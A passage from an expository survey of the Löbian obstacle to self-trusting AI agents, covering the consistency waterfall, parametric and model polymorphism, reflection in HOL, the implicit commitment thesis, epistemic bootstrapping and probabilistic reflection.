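Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a sequence of systems that are all sound, each of which proves only that the next is consistent. It is usually called the consistency waterfall. One way to build it starts from a ladder of ordinary systems, in which P₀ is PA and each Pⱼ₊₁ is PA plus the statement that Pⱼ is consistent. The system Cₙ then consists of PA and one further axiom:

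*If k is the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZFC, then Pₖ₋ₙ is consistent.*

If ZFC is consistent, no such k exists and the axiom is true for that reason alone. So Cₙ is sound.

Cₙ proves the consistency of Cₙ₊₁ by considering two cases. If ZFC is consistent, then Cₙ₊₁ is too, because ZFC proves that every Pⱼ is consistent and therefore proves the extra axiom of Cₙ₊₁, so everything Cₙ₊₁ proves is a theorem of ZFC. Now suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let k be the smallest code of a contradiction. (Cₙ can prove that k is larger than n + 1 by checking the first few numbers directly.) The extra axiom of Cₙ then implies that Pₖ₋ₙ is consistent. Pₖ₋ₙ assumes that Pₖ₋ₙ₋₁ is consistent, and in this case the extra axiom of Cₙ₊₁ is equivalent to that assumption. Everything Cₙ₊₁ proves is therefore a theorem of Pₖ₋ₙ, so Cₙ₊₁ is again consistent.

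By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, and none of these systems does. The agents can no longer trust every kind of conclusion. If the successor's system is consistent, the parent can rely on its proof that every number passes some calculation, such as a proof that no agent ever writes a wrong pair. If some number failed, the successor's system could prove that too, and would contradict itself. "Some later agent will press the button" is a different kind of statement, which a consistent system can prove even when it is false. Agent 0 therefore cannot complete step 3, so it finds no proof that someone else will press the button and presses it itself.

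### Counting down from an unknown number

In parametric polymorphism, parent and successor reason in the same system, K. Its language is that of arithmetic with one extra symbol, κ (kappa), which stands for some counting number that the axioms do not specify. Besides the axioms of PA, K has an axiom for every formula φ(κ):

*If κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).*

The agents state their goals in terms of κ. In the registers example, an agent acts only if it has a proof in K that no agent will write a wrong pair during the next κ steps. Suppose a parent considers building a successor with the same rule. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will have a proof in K that the κ steps after it takes over are safe, and the axiom allows the parent to infer that the first κ − 1 of them are. The parent can check the current step itself, which brings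 the total to κ, so it meets its own standard and can build the successor. The successor can use the same argument to build another.

By Löb's theorem, K would be inconsistent if it proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". But K proves this only on the condition that κ is greater than 0. If K could also prove that κ is greater than 0, it would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. It cannot prove that, because its axioms are all true when κ is 0. The extra axioms are trivially true in that case because their condition is false.

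This observation also shows that K is sound for every value of κ. Its axioms are true when κ is 0, so all its theorems are true when κ is 0. The axioms are then also true when κ is 1, because they require only that whatever K proves about κ holds of 0. So the theorems are true when κ is 1, which makes the axioms true when κ is 2, and so on. If K proves that the next κ steps are safe, someone reasoning outside K can conclude that every future step is safe. The agent can't draw that conclusion itself, because it can't prove that κ isn't 0, in which case the guarantee would cover no steps.

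Agents of this kind press the button. Suppose agent 1 leaves it unpressed after proving "if κ > 0, then a later agent will press". Agent 0 has to replace κ by κ − 1, so it gets only "if κ > 1, then a later agent will press", which is weaker than its rule requires. With a safety goal, the parent makes up for the lost step by taking care of one step itself, but it can't do this when the goal is only that someone will act at an unspecified time. Fallenstein also worked on a version that counts down through ordinals, which can express goals such as "do this eventually, but you may choose the deadline later".

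The main restriction is that goals must divide into steps. In the forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, written after a MIRI workshop on the subject, Abram Demski notes that such an agent trusts itself on only a subset of its goals, because it trusts a copy of itself to be safe on later decisions but not on the one it faces now. Demski also reports Yudkowsky's objection that the design satisfies the letter of self-trust more than its spirit. The agent still needs its successor to differ from itself, and it approves only because the passage of time makes exactly the required change.

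### Reflection inside a theorem prover

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) called the technique model polymorphism. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, then implemented it in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic, where statements can be about functions and properties as well as individual objects. They wanted machine-checked theorems of the form "if φ is provable, then φ".

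Fallenstein and Kumar use two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic that the program actually uses, and inner HOL is a description of that logic as a mathematical object. An earlier soundness theorem, also checked by machine, established that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of it, meaning every way of interpreting its symbols that makes its axioms true. To get from truth in every model to φ itself, they needed a model that matches the meanings of outer HOL. Their software constructs one for whatever formula the user supplies, and proves that the inner copy of the formula is true in the model exactly when the original is true. The automation takes about 1,800 lines of code in the language ML and 1,000 lines of supporting proof.

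By the second incompleteness theorem, HOL cannot prove that it has a model. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that cannot be reached from smaller sizes by taking sets of subsets or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists often study this assumption. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, Kumar had already shown that a model of set theory inside HOL yields a model of HOL. The new step was to derive the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

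The assumption makes the reflection one-sided. A user who assumes an inaccessible cardinal can trust proofs from the ordinary axioms of HOL, but not proofs that themselves assume an inaccessible cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate why this matters with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. If every update must keep the old replacement mechanism, designers need to establish only once that its proof checker is sound and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. If an update may also change the mechanism, the new version must be able to justify later updates in the same way, and one-sided reflection is not enough.

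Model polymorphism solves this with a counter. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let LC(t) be an assumption about t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The operating system installs v only if it receives a proof in inner HOL of:

*For every t, if LC(t), then Safe(t, v).*

From the existence of such a proof, outer HOL can derive:

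*For every t, if LC(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).*

The derivation requires one extra cardinal, but the designers may assume it. To show that the current system is safe for t + 1 updates, they only have to show that whatever it installs is safe for t, and they may use LC(t + 1) to do so, as the second statement requires. The counter falls by one on both sides, and the new version can impose the same requirement on its own successor. The designers must still assume LC(t + 1) for every t. ZFC plus a Mahlo cardinal, a considerably stronger assumption, provides a model in which this holds.

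The software proves these principles, but it does not contain an operating system that replaces itself. The funder Open Philanthropy had one outside expert and two of its own reviewers assess the work, and published their comments as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The outside expert knew of no earlier general-purpose theorem prover that supported reflective reasoning to any chosen depth. But the paper included no case study, so it was unclear whether the method would work at scale. The expert also noted that inner HOL did not seem to have an executable proof checker, which an updating system would need in order to examine the actual proof that arrives with each update.

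One internal reviewer wanted a comparison with other solutions to the operating-system problem. The other suggested two simpler options. One could add enough soundness axioms for any desired finite number of successors, or let an agent improve individual components as long as they kept certain weak properties. Both reviewers doubted that practical AI systems would face the problem.

Fallenstein and Kumar also discuss a different kind of solution, the theorem prover Milawa. Milawa replaces its whole proof checker if it receives a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could also prove. This avoids Löb's theorem because Milawa already relies on the old checker and does not have to prove that everything it can prove is true. But Milawa cannot adopt a checker that proves new truths. Fallenstein and Kumar propose a version of HOL that could, if it received a proof that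 the new checker was sound.

### Changing the arithmetic, the standard for action or the meaning of trust

The logician Dan Willard avoided the second incompleteness theorem by weakening arithmetic. His systems include an axiom that 0 = 1 cannot be proved from the system's axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent. Some of Willard's systems remain consistent because they can prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two numbers have a product.

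Whether a system can prove its own consistency also depends on the method of proof. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on distribution, the fact that proofs of A → B and of A can be chained into a proof of B. Willard's systems with addition prove their own consistency for semantic tableaux, a method that searches for a counterexample and shows that every attempt fails. Tableaux have no rule for chaining, so a chained argument may become enormously longer as a tableau. A system this weak cannot always prove that a number large enough to code the longer version exists.

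An agent with such a system could still confirm that 2 × 6 = 12 by dividing 12 by 2. But it could not prove that a program for multiplying any two numbers always has an answer to return. It would also know only that its system is consistent, which is weaker than knowing that the system is sound.

Weaver keeps ordinary arithmetic but changes what an agent needs before it acts. He adds a predicate for assertibility, which means having a perfect rational justification, and does not assume that whatever is assertible is true. His systems can prove that each of their own theorems is assertible. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the conclusion is "φ is assertible" and not φ. In his example of the machine M and its assistant M′, M can conclude that φ is assertible when it is alerted that M′ has proved φ. If assertibility is enough to permit an action, M can act without seeing the proof. The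 drawback is a permanent gap between what the agent may act on and what it may state as a fact.

Rogers (2021), in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, argues that the obstacle comes from treating a logic as a set of symbols without an interpretation. A formal system describes the world only through a map from its formulas to objects and facts. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can follow its own rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a game. A logic's soundness depends on this map, so no proof within the logic can settle whether it is sound. On Rogers's view, any agent that applies its conclusions already believes, outside the logic, that its interpretation is sound. That belief also covers other agents' proofs, so an agent should accept its successor's proofs for the same reason it accepts its own. Rogers proposes that the agent hold this belief with less than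 certainty and revise it when conclusions turn out false.

In the first reply to the post, a critic pointed out that if an agent reasons in a logic L, adding the belief that L is sound gives it a stronger logic, L′. The agent can then trust agents that use L, but not other agents that use L′. Rogers answered that the successor doesn't need the belief, because the parent only has to accept proofs in L. The critic then asked which logic the parent uses when it decides to build the successor. If it uses L′, the successor is weaker than the parent, as in a finite chain. If it uses L, it can't prove that building the successor is acceptable.

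Rogers accepted the mathematics but disputed the definition of trust, arguing that a definition under which an agent can't trust itself must be wrong. That may be right about people, who rely on arithmetic without having proved it sound. But the critic wanted a rule for when the agent should delegate, and Rogers had not supplied one. If the agent still requires a proof in L before it acts, the agent with the registers still can't delegate, whatever it believes about the interpretation of L.

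### Approving successors without endorsing oneself

A design that lets an agent trust its successors can still fail when the agent considers itself. Demski describes an agent that has a strict safety rule and examines its own program. If it cannot prove that it will be safe in future, it may want to shut itself down, which Demski calls the AI suicide problem. A waterfall agent avoids this by replacing itself with a version that has slightly weaker axioms, but it wants to rewrite itself whenever it looks at its own code. An agent that uses model polymorphism avoids both problems because it can approve of itself as it will be one step later.

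Trust in one's past self raises a similar problem. An agent that is running out of memory proves a difficult statement φ and writes it in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and infers that it once proved φ. It now has □φ but still can't infer φ. Weaver suggested that an agent should be willing to act on φ, □φ, □□φ or any longer string of boxes, without treating them as equivalent in its reasoning. The agent could then act on the notebook entry. According to Demski, this proposal solves neither the original problem of delegation nor the problem of learning from a copy, because an agent that observes a copy can prove that some number of boxes is right but not which number.

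An agent facing a slow computation may see an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, take a certain action. The agent can prove that the copy takes only actions the copy has proved safe, so it would like to save time by taking the same action. A waterfall agent cannot do this because it trusts only agents with weaker axioms than its own. An agent that uses model polymorphism trusts the copy about later decisions but not about this one.

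A commenter argued that agents should not pass this test. If someone told an agent that it was about to take some arbitrary action, the agent could reason that it takes only safe actions, conclude that this one was safe, and take it. Demski's revised version of the problem meets this objection by requiring that the copy reached its decision independently, or at least that any chain of imitation begins with an agent that checked the action.

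Patrick LaVictoire described a simple case in which agents with identical axioms do trust each other, and showed how easily that trust breaks. Each agent in an endless sequence can continue, quit or explode. Continuing is best if no later agent explodes; otherwise quitting is better. Every agent reasons in PA and works through a fixed list, checking at each step whether PA proves that a certain action secures a certain payoff. It takes the first action for which the check succeeds.

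Suppose every agent first checks whether PA proves that continuing secures the best payoff. If PA proves this for all of them, they all continue and nobody explodes, so continuing does secure the best payoff. PA can verify this implication, and Löb's theorem then provides the proof the agents need, much as it does for the programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Now suppose the next agent's first check is about exploding. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so that check would succeed and the next agent would explode. The current agent can't rule this out because it can't prove that PA is consistent, so it quits, even though the next agent would not have exploded. Whether these agents trust their successors therefore depends on the order in which they consider their options.

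The proposals that handle succession therefore leave open a more general form of self-trust. An agent may use a set of axioms in every decision and still be unable to endorse all their possible consequences together. *Self-referential theories* (2020) recounts a related result about idealised machines that know facts about arithmetic and about their own knowledge. A truthful machine of this kind cannot know both that it is truthful and exactly which program it runs. William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that it can know it is truthful and that it runs some program, as long as it doesn't know which one. This knowledge consists of infinitely many separate statements, and no single axiom expresses it. An agent that redesigns itself usually has to read its own program, so it is poorly placed to use this kind of self-knowledge.

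## Can accepting one's own reliability be justified without a proof?

Most mathematicians who work in PA believe that whatever it proves is true, and they can argue for this by induction on the number of lines in a proof. The axioms are true of the counting numbers, and each rule leads from true statements to true statements, so every theorem is true. PA cannot carry out this argument, because it cannot define truth for all its own sentences. The argument requires adding a truth predicate and applying induction to statements that contain it. Anyone who doubted induction in PA would be unlikely to accept it for these new statements. A soundness proof in ZFC has a similar weakness, since ZFC assumes much more than PA does. Philosophers have therefore asked whether someone who accepts PA can be justified in accepting its soundness without deriving it from something stronger.

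### Adding soundness again and again

In 1939 Alan Turing studied the effect of adding a system's consistency as a new axiom, then adding the consistency of the enlarged system, and so on through the ordinals. In 1962 Solomon Feferman did the same with the stronger soundness axioms that lead from T to T+1. He wrote that such axioms express "a certain trust" in the system they are about.

Both men showed that these progressions prove a surprising number of truths. Turing's theorem covers any true statement of the form "every number has property P", where a calculation can check P for each number. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. If it is true, some progression of consistency axioms proves it one step after the first infinite stage.

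The proof depends on how one describes an infinite stage. The system at that stage combines all the finite ones, and stating its consistency requires a program that lists its axioms. Many programs produce the same list. Turing's trick, applied to Goldbach's conjecture, uses a program that lists the axioms of a system U. The program lists the axioms of each finite stage in turn and also tests one even number after another. If it finds a counterexample, it adds the statement that U is consistent.

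If Goldbach's conjecture is false, U proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem U is inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in PA, so adding the axiom "U is consistent" to PA yields a proof of the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the program never finds a counterexample, U combines only the finite stages, and its consistency is the next axiom in the progression.

But nobody could use this to discover whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. A person who wants to add "U is consistent" needs a reason to believe it. The usual reason is that U only combines systems already accepted, but this assumes that the program never finds a counterexample. Leon Horsten and Matteo Zicchetti, in a chapter of *Modes of Truth* (Nicolai and Stern, 2021), point out that no finite stage proves that Turing's description and the ordinary one produce the same axioms.

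Feferman's completeness theorem has the same limitation. Feferman obtained every true statement of arithmetic by using soundness axioms and going further into the ordinals, but only with suitably chosen descriptions of the infinite stages. No algorithm can make all the right choices. If one could, it could be used to list every arithmetical truth, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

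In 1958 Georg Kreisel proposed a rule that excludes such choices. A progression may move to a new stage only if an earlier stage has proved that the description of the new stage describes an ordinal. Horsten and Zicchetti report that, under this rule, a progression of soundness axioms that starts from PA stops at the first ordinal α equal to ε_α. It proves much more than PA does, but it leaves many arithmetical truths unproved. It also gives no reason to take the first step, from PA to the soundness of PA.

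### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

Feferman thought that someone who accepts PA ought to accept its soundness on the same grounds. The general claim, now called the implicit commitment thesis, is that anyone who accepts a mathematical theory is committed to further statements that the theory does not prove, such as its soundness or consistency. The thesis is attractive because it would be odd to accept every axiom and be ready to accept every theorem, but have no opinion on whether one of the theorems is false.

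Brauer (2022) argues in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* that someone who is mathematically certain of a theory's axioms has no grounds to doubt any instance of its soundness schema. He calls a statement mathematically certain when there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. To doubt the instance for a statement φ, she would need a plausible case in which φ has a proof from the axioms but is false. At least one axiom would also be false in that case, and she has no grounds to doubt any of them.

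The argument assumes that she is already certain that whatever follows from true axioms by a proof is true. This is hard to deny, but the theory can't prove it. If a theory of PA's strength with finitely many axioms could prove, for every φ, "if these axioms hold and φ is provable from them, then φ", it could use its axioms to derive its own soundness schema, which Löb's theorem forbids. Brauer makes a good case that it is unreasonable to doubt soundness while being certain of the axioms, but he has not derived soundness from anything weaker. Similarly, *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (Łełyk and Nicolai, 2023) shows that seemingly weak assumptions about commitment imply the soundness schema with variables.

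Brauer also concludes that nobody, including a reasoner that studies itself, can be mathematically certain that an ordinary axiom system proves all and only the mathematically certain statements. Anyone who was certain of this could also be certain that the system was consistent, but the system does not prove its own consistency, so it would leave out a certain statement.

Walter Dean objected to the implicit commitment thesis on the ground that some people have good reasons to accept a theory and go no further. He called a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent case for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept statements the theory cannot prove. One of his examples is finitism, the view that mathematics should deal only with finite objects and operations one can carry out on them. According to William Tait, finitist arithmetic coincides with primitive recursive arithmetic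 (PRA), which is considerably weaker than PA. *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2019) explains that even for elementary arithmetic, a system weaker than PRA, adding the soundness schema with variables yields the full induction principle of PA, so a finitist who followed the thesis would have to give up finitism.

Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA captures exactly the truths one can perceive by grasping the structure of the counting numbers. On this view, the consistency of PA depends on further concepts, in particular the concept of a proof.

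Brauer replies that the finitist does not accept PRA as a whole. She accepts each of its principles when she meets it, but she has no general notion of a function, so she cannot recognise that a description of PRA describes what she accepts. Brauer's version of the thesis applies only to people who can recognise this. He concedes more to Isaacson, granting that a creature might understand numbers well enough to accept PA but have no general concept of proof, and that it would then not be committed to the soundness of PA. He therefore restricts the thesis to creatures that have the concept.

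Nicolai and Piazza defend a weaker version of the thesis, in which anyone who accepts a theory is committed to a "semantic core" that includes the claim that the theory's axioms are true. Whether the person must also accept the soundness schema depends on why she accepted the theory. The core is compatible with finitism because it implies no statements about numbers that the theory doesn't already prove. For the same reason, it doesn't help the agent with the registers, which needs the statement that its system is consistent, a statement about numbers that the system cannot prove.

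Halbach (2026) raises a different worry, the "overthinking" objection, in the lecture slides *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*. Adding the claim that a consistent system is sound can make the system inconsistent. Suppose a system proves, for each number separately, that it has a property P, but also has the axiom "some number lacks P". No finite proof reaches a contradiction, but the soundness schema with variables implies that every number has P, which contradicts the axiom. If accepting a system always commits people to its soundness, they have to check the consistency of that system and of everything they could reach by repeatedly adding soundness.

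### Entitlement without an argument

In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) defends the more modest thesis that someone who accepts PA can come to know that PA is consistent without justifying that claim. He does not think that she must go on to accept it. He leaves open whether anything similar works for soundness.

He starts from Crispin Wright's idea of a cognitive project, which consists of a question and a procedure for answering it, such as "What time is it?" and looking at a watch. Every project has presuppositions, and doubting one of them means doubting that the project is worth pursuing. According to Wright, a person is entitled to rely on a presupposition without evidence if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and if justifying it would depend on further presuppositions that are no more secure. Wright treats this as an entitlement to trust the presupposition but not to believe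 it.

Horsten describes how a mathematician could move from trusting a theory to believing that it is consistent. She accepts Peano arithmetic (PA) without reservation and has never considered whether it is consistent. She then notices that she is disposed to believe whatever PA proves, and realises that she would lose her commitment to it if she derived a contradiction. It would now be irrational for her to keep full belief in the axioms while treating a contradiction as a real possibility. She can either accept PA more cautiously or come to believe that it is consistent. Horsten says she is entitled to that belief even though she has given no argument for it. She can then use Gödel's coding to express the belief as a new statement of arithmetic.

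Horsten allows that a mathematician who goes through the same steps with ZFC may reasonably decide to trust ZFC a little less. Fully accepting a theory while doubting its consistency is incoherent, which gives her a reason to change one of the two attitudes but doesn't determine which one.

Horsten also requires that she was already justified in believing the axioms. He gives the example of a follower who believes whatever a guru teaches simply because he assumes the guru is holy. The follower could notice that he relies on the guru and come to believe that the guru is reliable, but he would not be entitled to that belief, because he had no justification for the teachings.

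Halbach finds Horsten's thesis too bold. He considers the system made up of PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is this system, but the axiom implies that the system is inconsistent, so anyone who added the claim that it is consistent would contradict herself. Horsten can answer that nobody knows the axioms of this system, since one of them is false. But Halbach insists that a person must be able to tell whether the conditions for an implicit commitment hold, and nobody can tell whether a system's axioms are true just by inspecting it. He adds that logicians have made bad mistakes even in setting up proof systems, and that he would not accept Horsten's approach in place of a soundness proof in a logic exam.

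### Alston on epistemic circularity

The guru's follower and the mathematician take the same steps, and neither can use them to find out whether the starting point was good. William Alston analysed this difficulty for ordinary sources of belief in his 1986 article *Epistemic Circularity*. Suppose someone tries to show that sense perception is reliable by listing its successes. She records that she believed at noon that there was a cup on the table, and there was, and that she believed at one o'clock that it was raining, and it was. After enough entries, she concludes that perception is usually right.

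The conclusion is not among the premises, so the argument is not circular in the usual logical sense. But she knows there was a cup on the table only because she saw it. To be justified in accepting the premises, she must already rely in practice on the truth of the conclusion. Alston called this epistemic circularity.

A person can check her eyesight by touching the cup she sees or asking a friend about it, but she then relies on touch or hearing, which are also forms of perception. Other basic sources of belief have the same problem. A diary can confirm a memory only for someone who remembers how to read and that the diary is hers. Any argument for the reliability of deduction uses deduction. In *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), Alston examined many attempts to defend perception without relying on it, and concluded that they either failed or relied on it after all.

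Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if a person can be justified in believing what she sees simply because her eyesight is reliable, without first having to justify the belief that it is. Her premises would then be justified, and she could be justified in the conclusion. But a crystal-ball gazer can produce the same kind of list by consulting the ball once to make each prediction and again to confirm it. His premises are unjustified because the ball is unreliable, and he can't discover this from the list.

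A person can be justified in relying on a source without being able to show that they are justified. A young child may be justified in believing that there is a dog in the garden, though she has no views about the reliability of eyesight. It seems impossible to show that a basic source is reliable, at least to an audience with real doubts. In 2004, Michael Bergmann argued that epistemic circularity is harmless when nobody has reason to question the source, but harmful when someone does question it and then appeals to it for an answer.

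Alston argued that it is reasonable to keep relying on perception, memory and reasoning, as long as they do not produce massive contradictions, because people have no alternative that they could defend without circularity. This is a practical reason to use these sources, but it is not evidence that they are accurate.

### The fuel gauge

In *Reliabilism Leveled*, an article published in 2000, Jonathan Vogel gave an example in which the circular argument looks plainly wrong. A driver called Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge, which in fact works well, although she has never checked it and has no particular evidence about it. One day she looks at it and reasons as follows:

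1. The gauge reads "full". (She sees this.)
2. The tank is full. (She believes the gauge.)
3. On this occasion, the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, so the gauge is right.

She repeats this on many days with many readings, never finds an error, and concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping.

Roxanne learns the fuel level only from the gauge, so her belief about the level always matches the reading, and it would match even if the needle were stuck. Suppose the gauge has four marks, the tank is equally likely to be at any of them, and Roxanne has credence 1/2 that the gauge is always right and 1/2 that it points at random. A reading of "full" then has probability 1/4 in either case, so her credence in the gauge stays at 1/2, and it would stay there after a thousand readings. If she checked three independent readings against a dipstick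 and all three matched, her credence would rise to about 0.98.

Step 2 assumes that Roxanne can believe the gauge's readings without already being confident in the gauge. On a probabilistic account, she needs considerable confidence in it first. With the same numbers, if her credence in the gauge is only 1/2, a reading of "full" gives her a credence of just 0.625 that the tank is full, which isn't enough to believe it outright. Bootstrapping seems to create confidence in the gauge only because the example grants this assumption.

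Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified, or amounts to knowledge, when a reliable process produces it. Roxanne's eyesight and gauge are both reliable. She then makes a simple deduction and an induction from a large number of true premises. If each step is legitimate, reliabilists seem forced to accept the result. They could reply that bootstrapping as a whole is an unreliable method, since people with broken gauges could use it to conclude that their gauges are reliable. But reliabilists normally judge an inference by whether it leads from true premises to true conclusions, and when the gauge is broken, many of the premises are false.

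Some reliabilists accept the result. James Van Cleve argued that the alternative is scepticism, because if people had to know that a source was reliable before they could learn anything from it, they could never begin. Others add a restriction. Michael Titelbaum argued in 2010 that bootstrapping is a "no-lose investigation", one that could support the hypothesis but never count against it. A reliabilist who bans such investigations can still say that Roxanne knows how much fuel she has, but not that she can use that knowledge to show that the gauge is reliable.

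Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another. They can say that Roxanne's list adds nothing to the coherence of her beliefs, because every entry comes from the same needle. She has a much better case if the readings also fit the litres she buys and the distance she drives, and if the car stops when the gauge reads "empty". Ernest Sosa combined this idea with reliabilism. He held that a reliable source is enough for "animal knowledge", but that "reflective knowledge" also requires a coherent view of why the source can be trusted. He accepted that this view must rest partly on the faculties it supports, and thought that no one could have a better kind of justification. But mistaken beliefs can also support one another, particularly when the faculty that produced them also judges how well they fit together.

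On Wright's account of default entitlement, Roxanne needs warrant to trust the gauge before she can learn anything from it, so she can't get that warrant from the readings. He says the same of the argument "I seem to see my hands, so I have hands, so there is an external world". The step from seeming to see hands to having them is reasonable only for someone already entitled to assume there is an external world. This explains what is wrong with bootstrapping, but it also means accepting that some of our most important assumptions need no evidence.

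Wright's conditions limit when someone can claim an entitlement to trust an instrument. Roxanne can check her gauge with a dipstick, whose reliability may be more secure, so she can't simply claim an entitlement to trust the gauge when it comes into question. Horsten makes a similar point about watches, which one can inspect. Entitlement is most plausible where every possible check would use the source being checked.

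### What a self-examining reasoner could conclude

Suppose a program that answers 95 out of every 100 questions correctly checks its reliability by reworking 1,000 of its past answers with the same procedure. The procedure always returns the same answer to the same question, so the program scores 1,000 out of 1,000. A program that answers only 60 out of every 100 correctly would get the same score.

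A reliabilist who accepts bootstrapping would say that the better program is justified in concluding that it is reliable and the worse one is not. That may be correct, but it doesn't help a program decide whether to trust itself, because the program doesn't know which of the two it is. Under Titelbaum's restriction, neither program learns anything from the audit, although the better one may still be justified in its individual answers.

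A coherentist would have both programs look for other evidence, such as answers obtained by different methods or predictions that could have failed. This could expose the worse program, which would disagree with an accurate outside method on about 400 of the 1,000 questions. Each program must still use its own reasoning to compare the answers, so it can test most of its abilities one at a time but not all of them together. A defender of entitlement would let a program rely on whatever it can't test this way, as long as it has no reason for doubt. If either program discovers a pattern of errors, it is no longer entitled to rely on the reasoning that produced them.

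Suppose the agent with the registers reasons in a system T and is justified in accepting T's axioms. Horsten's form of entitlement would let it reflect on this and come to believe that T is consistent. This was the one premise missing from its earlier argument, so it could now build a successor that acts only on T-proofs.

But the new belief also makes the agent's system stronger than its successor's, which was the critic's objection to Rogers's proposal. If the successor may reflect in the same way and act on what it then believes, the agent has to reflect again before it can trust the successor. However many times the agent reflects, it would need to reflect once more to trust a successor that can do everything the agent can.

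## Does Löb's theorem still apply when beliefs are probabilities?

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem still holds when "φ has a proof" is replaced by "I give φ high credence". If the theorem failed for credences, an agent might be able to trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does, without reflecting again at each handover. Armstrong found that one step of the usual proof fails, and that the theorem itself is false for any reasoner that knows an elementary rule of probability.

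### Where Löb's argument breaks

Write P(φ) for the credence an agent gives to φ. The agent's formal language has a symbol for P, so the agent can also have credences about its own credences. Löb's argument uses three facts about provability, and Armstrong gave each one a counterpart for high credence:

- Necessitation: if the system proves A, then for any number below 1 it also proves that P(A) is above that number.
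- Distribution: doubts add up. If P(A → B) is at least 0.97 and P(A) is at least 0.95, then P(B) is at least 0.92.
- Inner necessitation: if P(A) is at least 0.96, the agent is practically certain that P(A) is at least 0.96 minus some margin. The margin can be as small as one likes, but not zero.

Suppose the system proves "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ". Following Löb, take a sentence L that the system proves equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.95, then φ", and suppose that P(L) is at least 0.96. With a margin of 0.01, the agent is practically certain that P(L) ≥ 0.95. Its credence in L, and therefore in "if P(L) ≥ 0.95, then φ", is about 0.96 or more. By distribution, P(φ) is at least about 0.96, which is more than 0.9, so φ follows. The system has now proved "if P(L) ≥ 0.96, then φ".

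Proving L would require the same statement with 0.95 in place of 0.96, but the argument doesn't cover the case where P(L) is between 0.95 and 0.96. A smaller margin shrinks this range, but only a margin of zero would eliminate it.

Löb's theorem fails for credences, and the statement 0 = 1 is a counterexample. The system proves that 0 ≠ 1, so by necessitation it proves that its credence in 0 ≠ 1 is above 0.9. If it can also prove that its credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1, it proves that P(0 = 1) is below 0.1. It therefore proves "if P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1", since the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held for credences, the system would then have to prove 0 = 1, which a consistent system cannot do.

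A reasoner like Armstrong's can prove that it does not give 0 = 1 high credence. This is a gain in self-trust over PA, which cannot prove that it will never prove 0 = 1.

The gain does not extend to every statement. Suppose a system proved a soundness schema for credences, "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ" for every φ, and let N be a sentence equivalent to "P(N) is below 0.9". If P(N) were 0.9 or more, N would be true by the schema, so P(N) would be below 0.9, a contradiction. The system can carry out this argument, so it proves that P(N) is below 0.9, and hence proves N. By necessitation it also proves that P(N) is above 0.9, so it is inconsistent. An agent has little reason to want such a schema, since a well-calibrated reasoner is wrong about one in ten of the statements to which it gives credence 0.9.

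### A sentence about its own probability

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved in 2013 that an assignment of credences can approximately describe itself. If none could, Armstrong's conditions would be of little interest. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. A language that did would also contain a liar sentence, which is true exactly when it is not true. Christiano and his colleagues replaced the truth predicate with a probability function.

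The probability function P must be coherent, meaning that it assigns 1 to every sentence a base theory such as PA proves and 0 to every sentence the theory refutes, and that P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ). One can picture a coherent P as a set of weights on the theory's complete, consistent extensions, where P(φ) is the total weight of the extensions that contain φ.

They also required the assignment to know its own values. For every statement φ and all fractions a and b:

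*If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.*

The first P is the agent's actual credence, and the P inside the quotation marks is the agent's symbol for that credence. If the agent's credence in rain is 0.62, it must be certain that its credence is between 0.6 and 0.7, between 0.619 and 0.621, and so on for every open interval around 0.62.

The condition uses intervals because an agent that knew its exact credence in every sentence would contradict itself. Take a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is below 0.3". *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the result, phrases G as "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." An agent that knew its exact credence in G would know whether G was true, so its credence would have to be 0 or 1. But a credence of 0 would make G true and a credence of 1 would make it false, so in either case the agent would know that its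 credence was wrong.

With intervals, there is exactly one possible value:

1. Suppose P(G) is below 0.3. By the reflection condition, the agent is certain that P(G) is below 0.3. This is equivalent to G, so P(G) is 1, which is not below 0.3.
2. Suppose P(G) is above 0.3. The agent is then certain that P(G) is above 0.3, which makes G false, so P(G) is 0.
3. Both suppositions fail, so P(G) is exactly 0.3.

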